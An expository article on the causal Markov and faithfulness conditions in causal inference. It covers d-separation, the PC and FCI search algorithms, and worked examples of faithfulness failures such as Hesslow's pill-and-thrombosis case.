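# The Causal Markov and Faithfulness Conditions: What They Assume About How Data Are Generated, and What Happens to Causal Inference When They Fail

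## Causal graphs, conditional independence and the two conditions

The causal Markov condition and the faithfulness condition are two assumptions that connect causes with statistics. Researchers often have no experiment, only measurements, such as how much several thousand people smoke and how healthy they are. These data can show that smoking and illness go together, but not whether smoking makes people ill or some third factor causes both. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers found a way to recover part of the missing information. They drew causal relations as arrows in a diagram and worked out which statistical independences each diagram would produce. In constraint-based causal inference, researchers test the data for independences and discard the diagrams that do not fit. The causal Markov condition lets them infer independences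 from a diagram, and faithfulness lets them use independences to draw conclusions about the diagram.

### Dependence and screening off

A random variable is a quantity that can take different values with different probabilities, such as tomorrow's rainfall or whether a particular actor is ill tonight. Two random variables are dependent if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other, and independent if it does not.

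The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated dependence with a travelling theatre company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to his example. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together. On 10% of nights the food is tainted, and each of them then falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17²), but they are both ill on 7.3% (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01). When the leading lady is ill, the chance that the leading man is also ill is about 43%, compared with 17% overall.

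Now suppose the manager already knows whether the food was tainted. The leading man's chance of illness is 80% if it was and 10% if it was not. In either case, learning whether the leading lady is ill does not change that chance. In general, X and Y are independent given Z when P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z) for every value of Z that has positive probability. If X and Y are unconditionally dependent but independent given Z, then Z screens off X from Y, as the state of the food does here.

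### Causal graphs and their three basic patterns

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. Such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. It is acyclic because no sequence of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give the example of a match in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). Striking the match directly causes it to light if the graph leaves out the heat of the match tip. If the graph includes that heat, the strike causes the heat, which causes the flame. A variable's parents are its direct causes in the graph, and its descendants are all the variables it causes, directly or through other variables.

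Two arrows can connect three variables in three ways. In a chain, X → Z → Y, X influences Y through Z. For example, exposure to chickenpox leads to infection, which leads to a rash. Exposure and rash are dependent, but once a doctor knows that a child has the virus, learning where she caught it doesn't help predict the rash. In a common cause, X ← Z → Y, the two effects are also dependent, like the illnesses of the two actors. Conditioning on Z, which means looking only at cases where Z has a particular value, removes the dependence between X and Y in both patterns.

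The collider, X → Z ← Y, behaves the opposite way. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013; originally a 1988 paper) gives the example of a pavement that may be wet from rain or from a broken pipe, which are independent of each other. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, the pipe is broken on 10%, and the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of these has happened, which is on 28% of days. On a wet day, the chance that it has rained is 0.20/0.28, or about 71%. If the pipe is then found to be broken, that chance falls back to 20%, because the broken pipe is enough to explain the wet pavement. Conditioning on the collider has made the two causes dependent, although neither influences the other. Conditioning on one of the collider's effects, such as someone slipping, also creates a dependence, though usually a weaker one.

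Chains and common causes produce the same conditional independences, so we cannot distinguish X → Z → Y from X ← Z → Y using independences alone. A collider, X → Z ← Y, produces a different pattern, which makes colliders the main source of information about which way arrows point.

### d-separation

Larger graphs contain many overlapping patterns. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, devised a rule called d-separation (the d is for "directional") that handles them all. A path between X and Y is any route along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if at least one of the following holds:

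- some variable on the path that is not a collider there belongs to Z;
- some variable on the path is a collider there, and neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. Spirtes and colleagues compare a path to a pipe and the variables along it to valves, where a single shut valve blocks the path. Colliders start shut and all other valves start open. Conditioning on a collider or any of its descendants opens the collider's valve, and conditioning on a non-collider shuts its valve.

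Geiger and Pearl apply the rule to a graph of five numbered variables, which can represent parts of the pavement example. In this version, the season affects both rain and the pipe (frost bursts pipes), rain and a broken pipe each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement makes people slip. The arrows are Season → Rain, Season → Pipe, Rain → Wet, Pipe → Wet and Wet → Slip.

| Pair | Given | d-separated? | Why |
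|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, Pipe | nothing | no | Rain ← Season → Pipe is open |
| Rain, Pipe | Season | yes | Season shuts that path; the collider Wet shuts the other |
| Rain, Pipe | Season and Slip | no | Slip is a descendant of Wet and opens the collider |
| Season, Slip | Rain | no | Season → Pipe → Wet → Slip is still open |
| Season, Slip | Wet | yes | both paths run through Wet, which is not a collider on them |

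An analyst who controls for both Season and Slip, thinking that more controls are safer, brings back a dependence that controlling for Season alone removes.

### The causal Markov condition

The causal Markov condition has three common formulations. In the local form, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For the pavement graph, this implies that Rain and Pipe are independent given Season, Wet is independent of Season given Rain and Pipe, and Slip is independent of Season, Rain and Pipe given Wet.

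In its factorization form, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one term per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

For the pavement example, the product is P(Season) × P(Rain | Season) × P(Pipe | Season) × P(Wet | Rain, Pipe) × P(Slip | Wet). If every variable has two values, specifying this product takes 11 numbers, compared with 31 for an arbitrary joint distribution over the five variables.

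In its d-separation form, X and Y are independent given Z whenever Z d-separates them in the graph.

For a probability distribution paired with a DAG, the three forms are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how the factorization follows from the local form. If the variables are listed so that causes come before effects, probability theory alone allows the joint probability to be written as a product in which each variable is conditional on all the earlier ones. These include all its parents and none of its descendants, so by the local form all but the parents can be dropped. The local form follows from d-separation, because a variable's parents block every path from it to a non-descendant. A path that leaves the variable through a parent is blocked at that parent. A path that leaves through a child must meet a collider among the variable's descendants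 before reaching a non-descendant, and conditioning on the parents does not open that collider, because no parent is a descendant. The harder step is to show that every independence found by d-separation follows from the local form. Verma and Pearl (2013) prove this in *Causal Networks*, a 1988 paper, by building the graph up one variable at a time.

Geiger and Pearl also showed that d-separation identifies every conditional independence that the Markov condition implies. For any pair of variables that are not d-separated, they construct a distribution that satisfies the Markov condition but makes the pair dependent. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) contains a matching theorem about functions instead of probabilities: two variables are not d-separated exactly when some choice of functions for the graph lets a change in one alter the other.

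This mathematics holds whatever the arrows mean, and Richard Scheines's *An Introduction to Causal Inference* separates it from the causal assumption. If smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, then yellow fingers and cancer are independent given smoking. The absurd graph in which yellow fingers cause smoking and smoking causes cancer implies the same independence, so a distribution that satisfies the Markov condition for one graph satisfies it for both. The *causal* Markov condition is the further claim that the graph of the actual direct causes is one of those that the distribution fits. This is a claim about the world, and someone could deny it without making a mathematical error. The best-known argument for it starts from structural causal models, which are sets of equations giving each variable's value from its parents and a noise term.

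The claim assumes that the variables in the graph are causally sufficient, meaning that every common cause of two measured variables is itself measured. If the food is left out of the theatre example, the two illnesses remain dependent although neither actor makes the other ill, so a graph with two unconnected points would wrongly imply independence. Other omissions are harmless. Scheines notes that the smoking graph can leave out asbestos, which causes only the cancer, and the lung damage that lies between smoking and cancer. In the pavement graph, leaving out Season breaks causal sufficiency, but leaving out Rain and Pipe does not, because they influence Slip only through Wet. Spirtes and colleagues also allow the graph to omit a common cause that has the same value throughout the population, since a constant cannot produce a dependence.

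### Faithfulness and minimality

The Markov condition implies only independences, never that two variables are dependent, even when one causes the other. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it satisfies the condition for every distribution and is useless as an account of any particular one. Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It requires that the only independences in the distribution are those that the causal graph implies through d-separation. So if Z does not d-separate X from Y, then X and Y are dependent given Z. Many authors call a distribution "faithful" to a graph only when both conditions hold, and Pearl calls such a graph a perfect map of the distribution.

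Scheines borrows an example of a faithfulness failure from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Smoking harms health directly but also, implausibly, leads people to exercise more, which improves health. Suppose the system is linear with normally distributed noise, the direct effect of smoking on health is −0.3, its effect on exercise is +0.5, and the effect of exercise on health is +0.6. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3, so the total effect is zero. Smoking and health are then independent, though smoking affects health along two routes. The Markov condition holds because this graph implies no independences. Faithfulness fails, and an investigator who assumed it would wrongly conclude that smoking has no effect on health.

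Geiger and Pearl proved that for every DAG there is at least one distribution with all of the independences the graph implies and no others. However, many distributions have no DAG that captures their independences exactly.

A weaker condition, causal minimality, asks only that no arrow be superfluous. A distribution and a causal graph that satisfy the Markov condition also satisfy minimality if no proper subgraph, obtained by deleting one or more arrows, satisfies the Markov condition too. Faithfulness implies minimality in two steps:

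1. Suppose that deleting arrows, among them the one between X and Y, leaves a graph that still satisfies the Markov condition. X and Y are no longer neighbours, so some set Z d-separates them there, and they must be independent given Z.
2. In the original graph X and Y are neighbours, so no set d-separates them, and faithfulness forbids that independence.

Minimality does not imply faithfulness. The smoking example violates faithfulness but satisfies minimality, because removing any of its three arrows would imply an independence that the distribution lacks, such as smoking being independent of health given exercise. Minimality may also be more than a preference for simple graphs. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, argue that minimality follows from the causal Markov condition and the view that causes are things one could intervene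 on to change their effects, provided that every combination of values has positive probability.

### Origins

Using arrows to reason about statistics goes back to the American geneticist Sewall Wright, who published his method of path analysis in 1921. Wright gave each arrow a number for the strength of the influence it represented, then calculated the correlations that the diagram would produce. The diagram came mainly from the investigator's prior knowledge, and Wright did not propose to discover it from the correlations. According to *Wright’s path analysis*, a history of the method, path analysis could hardly have come sooner because it depended on the correlation coefficients that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson had introduced two decades before.

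The Markov condition descends from Reichenbach's common cause principle, published in *The Direction of Time* (1956). The principle holds that if two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause C. C makes each of them more probable, and A and B are independent both given C and given its absence. The Markov condition implies a general version of this. If X and Y are dependent, then some path between them contains no collider. Such a path either follows the arrows from one variable to the other, making one a cause of the other, or descends to both from a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Reichenbach warns against treating this as a proof of the principle, because the usual grounds for the Markov condition already assume that causally unrelated influences are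 independent.

Harri Kiiveri, Terry Speed and John Carlin proposed a version of the causal Markov condition in 1984. Pearl defined minimality and faithfulness in 1988. According to Scheines, Pearl's work began as a search for a compact way for artificial agents to store probabilities. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines then adopted the causal Markov, minimality and faithfulness conditions as axioms and used them to develop methods for inferring causes from data.

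## How constraint-based search turns independences into a causal graph

The best-known constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991 and named after their first names. It takes a list of the independences among the variables and returns a causal graph or, more often, a partly directed graph that represents several causal graphs. PC relies on the causal Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and the absence of causal cycles. In practice the list comes from statistical tests, which can give wrong results, but we will assume for now that it is complete and correct, to make it easier to see what the Markov and faithfulness conditions contribute.

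### The PC algorithm on four variables

In the pavement example without the season, rain and a broken pipe are independent of each other. The true graph has the arrows Rain → Wet, Pipe → Wet and Wet → Slip. Rain and the pipe make a wet pavement likely but do not fully determine whether it is wet. If they did, Wet would not vary once Rain and Pipe were known, so Wet and Slip would be independent given Rain and Pipe, and faithfulness would fail. The investigator knows the independences but not the graph.

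PC starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables, six edges in all. For each pair, it then looks for a separating set, meaning a set of other variables given which the two are independent. It tries the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs, choosing only from the current neighbours of one of the two variables. When it finds a separating set, it deletes the edge and records the set.

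| Size of conditioning set | Independences found | Edges deleted | Separating set recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rain and Pipe | Rain – Pipe | the empty set |
| 1 | Rain and Slip given Wet; Pipe and Slip given Wet | Rain – Slip, Pipe – Slip | {Wet} for both |
| 2 | none | none | none |

The remaining edges are Rain – Wet, Pipe – Wet and Wet – Slip. They form the skeleton, which is the graph without its arrowheads. Four variables allow 24 tests (six pairs, each with four possible conditioning sets). If PC processes the variables in the order Rain, Pipe, Wet, Slip, it runs 17 of these tests.

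The next step finds the colliders. PC looks at every unshielded triple X – Z – Y, in which Z is a neighbour of both X and Y but X and Y are not neighbours of each other. Conditioning on Z opens the path if Z is a collider and blocks it otherwise, so a separating set for X and Y never contains Z if Z is a collider and always contains it if not. PC therefore only has to check whether the set it recorded for X and Y contains Z. For Rain – Wet – Pipe that set is empty, so Wet is a collider and the arrows are Rain → Wet ← Pipe. For Rain – Wet – Slip and Pipe – Wet – Slip the recorded set is {Wet}, so Wet is not a collider in either triple.

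The last step uses these arrows to orient other edges. Since the graph contains Rain → Wet, an arrow Slip → Wet would make Wet a collider between Rain and Slip. The previous step ruled that out, so the edge must be Wet → Slip. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) lists two further rules of this kind. One orients X – Y as X → Y whenever the graph already contains X → Z → Y, because the opposite direction would create a cycle. PC repeats the rules until none applies. In this example, it recovers the whole graph from three independences.

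### Why the output is usually a class of graphs

Complete recovery is unusual, and adding Season back to the graph is enough to prevent it. *The three faces of faithfulness* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2015) traces PC on a five-variable graph with the same structure as the full pavement example. Every pair of variables is unconditionally dependent, so PC removes no edges without conditioning. Conditioning on a single variable removes four edges: Rain – Pipe given Season, and Season – Slip, Rain – Slip and Pipe – Slip given Wet. Conditioning on both Rain and Pipe then removes Season – Wet.

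The set recorded for Rain and Pipe is {Season}. It does not contain Wet, so Wet is a collider between them, and Wet → Slip follows as before. It does contain Season, so Season is not a collider. That excludes Rain → Season ← Pipe but leaves three possibilities:

- Season → Rain and Season → Pipe
- Rain → Season → Pipe
- Pipe → Season → Rain

These are the common cause and the two chains, which imply the same independences. Anyone who knows that rain does not cause winter can choose among them, and most implementations of the PC algorithm let the user forbid an arrow based on such knowledge.

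Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two causal graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same colliders in unshielded triples. PC represents the class as a partly directed graph, in which an edge is directed if it points the same way in every member of the class and undirected otherwise. If the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and the list of independences is correct, PC provably returns this graph for the class that contains the true causal graph.

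X → Y and Y → X are equivalent, so a search over two variables alone can never determine which is the cause. If every pair of variables is joined, there are no unshielded triples, and the equivalence class contains one graph for each ordering of the variables, which is 6 graphs for three variables and 120 for five. Even so, the graphs in a class may agree about the effect an investigator cares about. In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes point out that in all three graphs of the five-variable class, intervening on the fourth variable (here Wet) changes the probability of the fifth (Slip) by the same amount. This amount can be calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities.

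### Which condition supports which step

One requirement for deleting edges correctly is that any two variables that are not neighbours in the true graph are independent given some set of other variables. The Markov condition guarantees this. In a graph without cycles, at least one of the two variables is not a descendant of the other. Suppose Y is not a descendant of X. Y is not a parent of X either, so the Markov condition makes X and Y independent given X's parents. PC will come across this set as long as X's parents are all still among X's current neighbours.

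The search also needs a guarantee that when it finds two variables independent given some set, there is no arrow between them. The Markov condition doesn't provide this, but faithfulness does. No set d-separates two neighbours, so under faithfulness they are dependent whatever the conditioning set. PC therefore never deletes the edge between a variable and its parent, which keeps the parents available for later tests.

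Finding colliders also relies on both conditions. By the Markov condition, the two ends of an unshielded collider have at least one separating set that omits the middle variable, and the two ends of an unshielded non-collider have at least one that includes it. Faithfulness adds that every separating set for a collider omits the middle variable and every one for a non-collider includes it, so PC can rely on whichever set it recorded. The final step uses only the absence of cycles and the assumption that the earlier steps have found every unshielded collider, so it needs no further link between causes and probabilities.

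Scheines shows that the Markov condition alone can leave many graphs possible. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are unconditionally independent, and no other independence holds among X₁, X₂ and X₃. The Markov condition rules out any graph that implies some other independence. This leaves the collider X₁ → X₃ ← X₂ and all six acyclic graphs that join every pair of variables, since those six imply no independences. (Scheines counts nine remaining graphs, which fits if the count includes the two triangles whose arrows form a cycle.) Faithfulness also requires the graph to imply the independence that was found, and only the collider does.

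### Spurious edges when the Markov condition fails

If the Markov condition fails, two variables with no arrow between them can stay dependent whatever the search conditions on, and PC then keeps an edge that should not be there. The simplest reason is an omitted common cause. Suppose the season influences both rain and the pipe, but the investigator measures only Rain, Pipe, Wet and Slip. Rain and Pipe are dependent given every subset of the other measured variables, so PC keeps the edge between them.

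That edge also prevents PC from orienting any of the others. Because Rain and Pipe are now neighbours, Rain – Wet – Pipe is no longer an unshielded triple, and PC does not look for a collider there. The two remaining unshielded triples, Rain – Wet – Slip and Pipe – Wet – Slip, are not colliders. The output therefore has four undirected edges. It represents eight graphs, all of them incorrect, including two in which slipping makes the pavement wet.

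### Lost edges and wrong arrowheads: pills, pregnancy and thrombosis

When faithfulness fails, PC can delete true edges or record misleading separating sets. The standard illustration comes from a case Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (the formation of blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The pill thus raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another.

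Hesslow was arguing against the theory that a cause must make its effect more probable, and the original case does not involve an exact balance. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, describes it as one in which pills lower the overall chance of thrombosis among fertile, sexually active women under 35 who do not smoke. Later writers on faithfulness made the two routes cancel exactly, as they do in the smoking example. The following linear version does the same. It treats pill use B, pregnancy P and thrombosis T as continuous quantities, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short:

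P = −0.5B + noise

T = 0.4B + 0.8P + noise

B and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The variance of P is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The covariances are:

- Cov(B, P) = −0.5
- Cov(B, T) = 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0
- Cov(P, T) = 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.8

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = 0.8 × (noise of P) + (noise of T). B cancels, so B and T are independent.

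PC first tests each pair given the empty set. It finds B and T independent, so it deletes the edge between them and records the empty set as their separating set. It keeps the other two edges because B and P remain dependent given T, and P and T remain dependent given B. This leaves the unshielded triple B – P – T. Since the separating set does not contain P, PC makes P a collider and outputs B → P ← T. This graph omits the pill's direct effect on thrombosis and shows thrombosis as a cause of pregnancy.

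Neither collecting more data nor checking the output against the independences in the data would reveal the error. Zhang and Spirtes classify this as an undetectable failure, because the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph. In the numerical version, the wrong graph reproduces every variance and covariance if T has variance 1.64 and P = −0.5B + 0.49T + noise, with noise variance 0.61. If the variables are normally distributed, it then reproduces the whole distribution.

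Although PC's graph is wrong, it correctly predicts that changing pill use alone has no effect on thrombosis, since the two routes cancel. Its other predictions fail. It predicts that preventing pregnancy by some other method would not affect thrombosis, when in fact this would reduce it. It also predicts that the pill has no effect on a woman who cannot become pregnant, but for her P stays fixed and each unit of pill use raises T by 0.4. In Hitchcock's terms, PC gets the net effect right but misses the component effects. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs the net effect, while a manufacturer trying to make a safer pill needs to know that there is a harmful route to remove.

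If the direct effect were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the covariance of B and T would be 0.1, faithfulness would hold, and PC would keep all three edges. With every pair joined, the output would have no arrowheads and would represent six graphs. This correct output is much less informative than the wrong one, but a missing edge can lead to a wrong causal conclusion where an extra edge tends to leave the question open. The example lends some support to Malinsky (2024), who argues in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* that investigators who want to estimate a causal effect should above all limit the chance of wrongly removing an edge, and should prefer denser graphs.

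Arrowheads can also be wrong when the skeleton is correct. Suppose the pill raises thrombosis only through a clotting chemical C, so that the true arrows are B → C → T and B → P → T, and the two routes again cancel. B and T are not neighbours, so PC is right to delete their edge. However, PC finds them independent given the empty set and records that as the separating set, whereas the Markov condition implies independence given {C, P}. Neither C nor P is in the recorded set, so PC makes both of them colliders, with arrows from thrombosis to pregnancy and to the chemical. PC also finds C and P independent given B. T is not in that separating set, so PC makes T a collider too, with arrows from C and P to T. The edges C – T and P – T would then have to point both ways, which no causal graph allows.

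This contradiction is a sign that faithfulness has failed. A more direct sign is that B and T are also independent given {C, P}. In a faithful distribution, C and P would each have to be in every set that separates B and T or in none of them. PC does not detect this inconsistency because it stops testing a pair of variables once it has deleted the edge between them.

### Unmeasured common causes

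The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm, published in 1995, does not assume causal sufficiency. It still assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, but for a larger graph that may include unmeasured variables. FCI deletes edges as PC does and then runs extra tests, because when there are hidden common causes, the only set that separates two variables may include variables that are neighbours of neither. In its output, an arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end of the edge, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independences do not determine which is true. In the four-variable pavement example, FCI puts arrowheads at Wet on the edges from Rain and Pipe, with circles at the far ends, because Rain may cause the wet pavement or something unmeasured may cause both, and the same holds for Pipe. The arrow from Wet to Slip keeps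 its tail. Scheines confirms that in every graph with this pattern of independences, including graphs with hidden causes, the third variable (here Wet) causes the fourth (Slip). When the season influences both Rain and Pipe but goes unmeasured, FCI keeps the edge between them and puts circles at both ends, which allows for a hidden common cause.

### Three uses of faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes distinguish three ways faithfulness helps this kind of search. It narrows down the set of possible graphs, reduces the number of tests, and allows tests that need less data. Philosophers have mostly discussed the narrowing, for which faithfulness is stronger than necessary.

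A condition weaker than faithfulness requires that no other graph satisfying the Markov condition for the data imply all the independences that the true graph implies and more. Suppose the distribution is faithful to a graph H, and a graph G satisfies both the Markov condition and this weaker one. Every independence that G implies holds in the data, and H implies every independence in the data, so H implies all that G does. By the weaker condition, H cannot imply more, so G and H imply the same independences and belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Whenever a faithful graph exists, the weaker condition therefore selects the same class as faithfulness.

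The speed gained from faithfulness is harder to replace. The SGS algorithm, named after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, follows directly from the facts about d-separation, but for each pair of variables it may have to try every subset of the others. With 20 variables, that is 190 pairs with 262,144 subsets each, or about 50 million tests. PC avoids most of these tests because faithfulness allows it to delete an edge after finding a single independence, to consider only the remaining neighbours from then on, and to decide whether each unshielded triple is a collider by looking up one recorded set. Under the weaker conditions that Zhang and Spirtes consider, the known algorithms have to restore some or all of these checks.

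The amount of data needed depends more on the size of the conditioning sets than on the number of tests. Testing whether X and Y are independent given 100 two-valued variables means comparing cases that agree on all 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so even a million cases would leave almost every combination empty. Zhang and Spirtes put the practical limit at four or five conditioning variables for categorical data with a few thousand cases. For normally distributed data, adding a conditioning variable is about equivalent to losing one case, but the standard test breaks down when it involves more variables than cases. Studies of gene regulation often have thousands of variables and a few dozen samples. SGS cannot run on such data, but PC can because it tries small conditioning sets first and usually stops before it reaches large ones.

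Some algorithms begin by testing whether each pair of variables is independent given all the others. This takes few tests, but each one needs the most data because it conditions on as many variables as possible.

Zhang and Spirtes's analysis shows that an investigator who replaces faithfulness with a weaker condition can in principle learn as much, or nearly as much, from the independences, but needs more computing time and larger samples. This is not evidence that faithfulness is true, and Zhang and Spirtes do not present it as such.

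### Constraint-based search in current practice

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) compares six general-purpose software libraries, all of which include PC or a close variant and two of which include FCI. The usual test for continuous data is Fisher's Z, which checks whether X and Y remain correlated after controlling for the conditioning variables. The absence of this correlation is equivalent to conditional independence only under restrictive assumptions, such as normally distributed data. Errors in these tests lead to the same kinds of mistakes in the graph as failures of the Markov and faithfulness conditions. The search keeps a spurious edge when a test misses an independence. If a test misses a dependence, the search deletes a true edge and records a separating set that may lead it to put arrowheads in the wrong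 place.

These mistakes also make the result depend on the order of the variables, because each deletion changes which conditioning sets PC tries next. With a correct list of independences, the order would make no difference. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on measurements of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, using 25 random orderings. Each run produced a skeleton of roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared in every run, while about 2,000 appeared in half of the runs or fewer. Their remedy, now widely used as PC-stable, is to update the lists of neighbours only after finishing all the tests with conditioning sets of a given size.

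The number of tests remains a problem when some variable has many neighbours. If one effect has 20 independent causes, PC soon deletes the edges between the causes, but it then tests each of the 20 true edges against every subset of the other 19 causes, which takes more than ten million tests. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proves that many of these tests are avoidable. The number that no method can avoid depends on the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undirected edges in the graph of the equivalence class. If the group has s members, any constraint-based algorithm needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests (1,013 for a group of ten), because each of that many subsets could be the only one that would expose a missing edge. In the example with 20 causes, every edge has an arrowhead,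 so there is no such group.

Greedy Ancestral Search, the algorithm proposed by Franquesa Monés and colleagues, comes close to this minimum by working out which variables come earlier in the causal order while it deletes edges. On a data set about aircraft wing noise with six variables, it needed 46 tests, compared with 104 for PC. But only PC correctly found no causes for the angle of the wing, which the experimenters had set. Greedy Ancestral Search gave the angle causes because the sound frequency and the length of the wing section were independent in the data but dependent given the angle, which is the pattern of a collider. Franquesa Monés and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes can produce the same pattern. In their simulations, PC was accurate on sparse graphs but fell well behind on dense ones.

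Users typically take faithfulness and the assumptions behind their tests as given, according to Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025) in *Internal Incoherency Scores for Constraint-based Causal Discovery Algorithms*. The paper's scores are meant to expose violations by measuring inconsistencies within a run of the algorithm. Such a score could in principle detect the conflicting separating sets in the pill example with the clotting chemical, but the three-variable version contains no inconsistency to detect.

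## Whether the conditions describe how data are generated or only a distribution

The data in the three-variable pill example show no inconsistency because the Markov and faithfulness conditions relate a graph to a probability distribution, and a distribution can satisfy both for a graph that does not describe how the data were produced. Each condition therefore has two readings. On the distributional reading, a graph summarises which variables are independent given which others, and its arrows need not represent anything. On the causal reading, the conditions are claims about the graph whose arrows represent the direct causal relations that produced the data. Constraint-based search needs the causal reading, but the independences it works from are evidence only about the distributional one.

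### Every distribution fits a complete graph

A complete graph, one that joins every pair of variables, implies no independences, so it satisfies the Markov condition for every distribution, whatever order its arrows follow. The five pavement variables have 120 possible orders, so at least 120 graphs satisfy the condition whatever the data. In 24 of the complete graphs, slipping comes first and influences every other variable, including the season.

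The distribution in the theatre example can also be factored in reverse, with the leading man's illness first, the leading lady's second and the food last. The man is ill on 17% of nights. The lady is ill with probability 43% when he is ill and 12% when he is not. The food is tainted with probability 88% if both are ill, 16% if only one is, and about half a percent if neither is. Multiplying these probabilities gives exactly the distribution that the tainted food produced. Read causally, though, the reversed graph means that the man's illness causes the lady's and that both illnesses cause the food to be tainted. Minimality does not exclude this graph, because deleting any of its three arrows would imply an independence that does not hold. Its only drawback is that it needs seven parameters, while the true graph needs five. A comment under the forum post *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily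 causal* makes a similar complaint about a network with two backwards arrows and a spurious one, which seems far more wrong than its one extra parameter would suggest.

We therefore learn nothing about causes from the fact that some graph satisfies the Markov condition. The causal Markov condition makes a claim that could be false, because the actual causes, not the distribution, determine which graph it applies to. If the actors kept falling ill together after eating good food, that would be evidence against the condition or the graph.

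Faithfulness differs in that some distributions have no faithful graph, so the claim that some graph is faithful to a given distribution can be false. But this claim is still not causal, because the chain in which the man's illness taints the food, which then makes the lady ill, is as faithful to the theatre distribution as the true graph is.

Definitions of faithfulness vary in how much of the causal interpretation they include. In *The three faces of faithfulness*, Zhang and Spirtes define it for a distribution that a causal structure generates, which makes it a claim about the world that may be false. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) state the Markov condition in the same way but treat faithfulness as a rule for choosing among the graphs that satisfy that condition, preferring those that imply all the observed independences. Such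 a rule cannot be false, but it can select the wrong graph, as it does in the pill example.

### Failures of faithfulness that the data can reveal

Philosophers had mostly argued about how often faithfulness fails and in which fields. In their paper on detecting unfaithfulness, Zhang and Spirtes ask how far anyone can test it. Suppose the Markov condition holds but the distribution is not faithful to the true causal graph. If it is not faithful to any other graph either, the failure is detectable, because someone with a complete list of the independences could show that no graph implies exactly that list, without knowing anything about the causes. If the distribution is faithful to some other graph, the failure is undetectable.

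The pill example is of the undetectable kind because its distribution is faithful to the graph in which pill use and thrombosis both cause pregnancy. Knowing that the thrombosis came after the pregnancy would expose the error, but the list does not include that information.

Zhang and Spirtes illustrate a detectable failure of faithfulness with a story by the philosopher Michael McDermott. A man plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button. The day before, a dog bites off his right forefinger, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite influences how he presses the button (right hand, left hand or not at all), which influences whether the bomb explodes. Suppose he presses the button with probability 90% whether or not the dog has bitten him, and the bomb explodes with probability 95% if he presses it and 2% if he does not. The probability of an explosion is then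 85.7% with or without the bite, so bite and explosion are independent. They are also independent given how he presses the button, as the Markov condition requires. No graph can be faithful to both independencies, because the button variable would have to be a collider between bite and explosion for the first and a non-collider for the second.

This failure depends on how the investigator defines the variables. If two variables replace the button variable, one for which hand he favours and one for whether he presses, the bite influences only the first and the explosion depends only on the second, so faithfulness holds.

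Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, repeats an example of Pearl's that has no intermediate step. A bell rings if two fair coins land the same way up. Each coin is independent of the bell and of the other coin, yet any two of the three results determine the third. Neighbours in a faithful graph are dependent, so a faithful graph would have no edges here, because every pair is independent. But a graph without edges implies that one coin and the bell are independent given the other coin, which is false. No graph is therefore faithful. The same independences hold without determinism, for example if the bell rings 90% of the time when the coins match and 10% of the time when they differ.

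PC detects neither of these failures, though both are detectable. In the bomb example, it relies on the first independence it finds and outputs a graph in which the explosion influences the button. In the bell example, it deletes every edge and stops. Extra tests would reveal this second failure but not which variable is the effect, because each of the three graphs with a single collider satisfies both the Markov condition and minimality. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) introduces a condition under which a search can detect failures like the one in the bell example and, in some circumstances, recover part of the graph.

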